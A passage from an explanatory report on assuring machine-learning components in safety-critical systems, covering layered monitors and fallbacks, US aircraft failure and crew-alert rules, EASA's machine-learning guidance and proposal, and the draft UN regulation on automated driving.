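The layers do not have to be fully independent for this to work. Suppose the main system gets into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the second system resolves 99% of these cases. The emergency brakes then act once in 100,000 hours. If 10% of the main system's failures also defeat the second system, the brakes act about once in 9,200 hours, which is worse but may still be tolerable. Shared failures make abrupt braking more frequent, but safety still depends on the brakes.

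A simple last resort may not cover enough hazards, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. For example, radar with emergency braking might serve in slow traffic, while longer-range cameras with non-AI software might adjust speed on motorways. Another component would have to detect which conditions apply, and engineers would have to assure that component too.

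Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. An automated bus on its own closed track, for example, does not need to recognise cyclists. Later results have not removed the objection for vehicles that need complex perception. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues tested in 2026 missed about half of the runway detector's errors.

### Which rules are binding

Binding rules for aircraft already cover system failures and alerts. The documents written specifically for machine learning in aviation are guidance or proposals, and the new United Nations regulation on automated driving has not yet taken effect:

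| Document | Force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on aircraft system failures, 14 CFR 25.1309 | Binding | In force, revised in 2024 |
| US rule on crew alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322 | Binding | In force, revised in 2010 |
| FAA advisory circular on crew alerts | Guidance | Issued in 2010 |
| EASA concept paper on machine learning | Guidance | Issue 2 published |
| EASA's proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Three-month consultation opened in November 2025 |
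| UN regulation on automated driving, draft No. 185 | Binding after adoption, on countries that apply it | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| UN interpretation document on automated driving | Guidance | In draft, due for discussion in September 2026 |

### Aircraft failures and crew alerts

Rules for large aircraft set limits on how often a failure may happen, based on how much harm it could do. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing, it must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the life of all aircraft of that type. That means about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause such a failure. If an undetected failure of the sensor in the example above could bring down the aircraft, a rate of one in 100 million hours would be ten times too high, even with perfect independence, so the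 aircraft would need another safeguard.

According to the US Department of Transportation's (2013) summary, section 25.1309(c) also requires that the crew be warned of unsafe system conditions and be able to take corrective action. Designers must also minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. The FAA has since revised its system safety rules in a final rule published on 27 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), which covers section 25.1309 and related sections, including those on flight controls and engine installation. The eCFR, the continuously updated online version of US federal rules, still listed section 25.1309 in July 2026.

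A separate rule sets out what an alert must achieve. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), alerts must give the crew the information to identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do, if anything. The crew must be able to notice and understand them in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear at once. The rule ranks alerts by urgency:

- a warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response
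- a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response
- an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response

Aircraft warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. A caution that only lit up yellow, like Tesla's revised "FSD Degraded" alert, would break this rule. Designers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

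The rule dates from November 2010, the year after the crash of Air France flight 447, on which none of the alerts indicated that the airspeed readings were false. Alerts must also stop when the condition that triggered them ends, so a system has to distinguish the end of a stall from the loss of the data used to detect it.

The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010) gives guidance on how to comply. Manufacturers can evaluate alerts in a laboratory, a simulator or flight, and they may have to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts, according to the US Department of Transportation. Europe adopted its counterpart in June 2011. Despite the similar rules, an FAA working document records that the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities later disagreed about the use of flags on the main flight display to tell a pilot that an instrument has failed.

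### Machine learning in aviation

These aircraft rules also apply to equipment that uses machine learning, but they include no method for showing that a learned component is reliable. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people (level 1) or work together with them (level 2).

Dario and colleagues explain that EASA applies the operational design domain to the learned component itself. The designer of a runway detector therefore has to state the conditions under which the detector is meant to work, such as places and times of day, as well as the conditions for the aircraft. Dario and colleagues also report that EASA stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data.

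In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into detailed specifications. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and is meant to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The framework is generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit it into the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the consultation as a chance to influence how the legal framework is designed, so details may change before anything becomes binding.

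### Automated cars

The draft UN regulation would require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that cars must record safety-relevant data.

Real-world trials alone could not show that a car matches human drivers on fatal accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over one per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n calculation, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal accident to support that rate at 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to do this, and a software update during that time could undermine the result.

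The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation. It counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. This timetable is longer than the one UN News reported in June 2026, which had the regulation entering into force in roughly a month. Until the new regulation takes effect, older ones continue to apply, such as No. 157 on automated lane keeping.

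A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation is more detailed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, write a safety case for the whole driving task, and monitor and report on the cars after sale. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that changes put forward in June would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, whether by a fallback, redundant or diverse systems, or removal of the automated function. Manufacturers would also have to document what each simulation tool covers and where its limits lie. On Hakuto-R, a statement of the simulation's limits might have prompted someone to ask about the crater's rim.

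The guidance for interpreting these rules is less advanced. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a spring draft that still needed restructuring before its September discussion. The guidance is meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide and help authorities in different countries apply the requirements in the same way.
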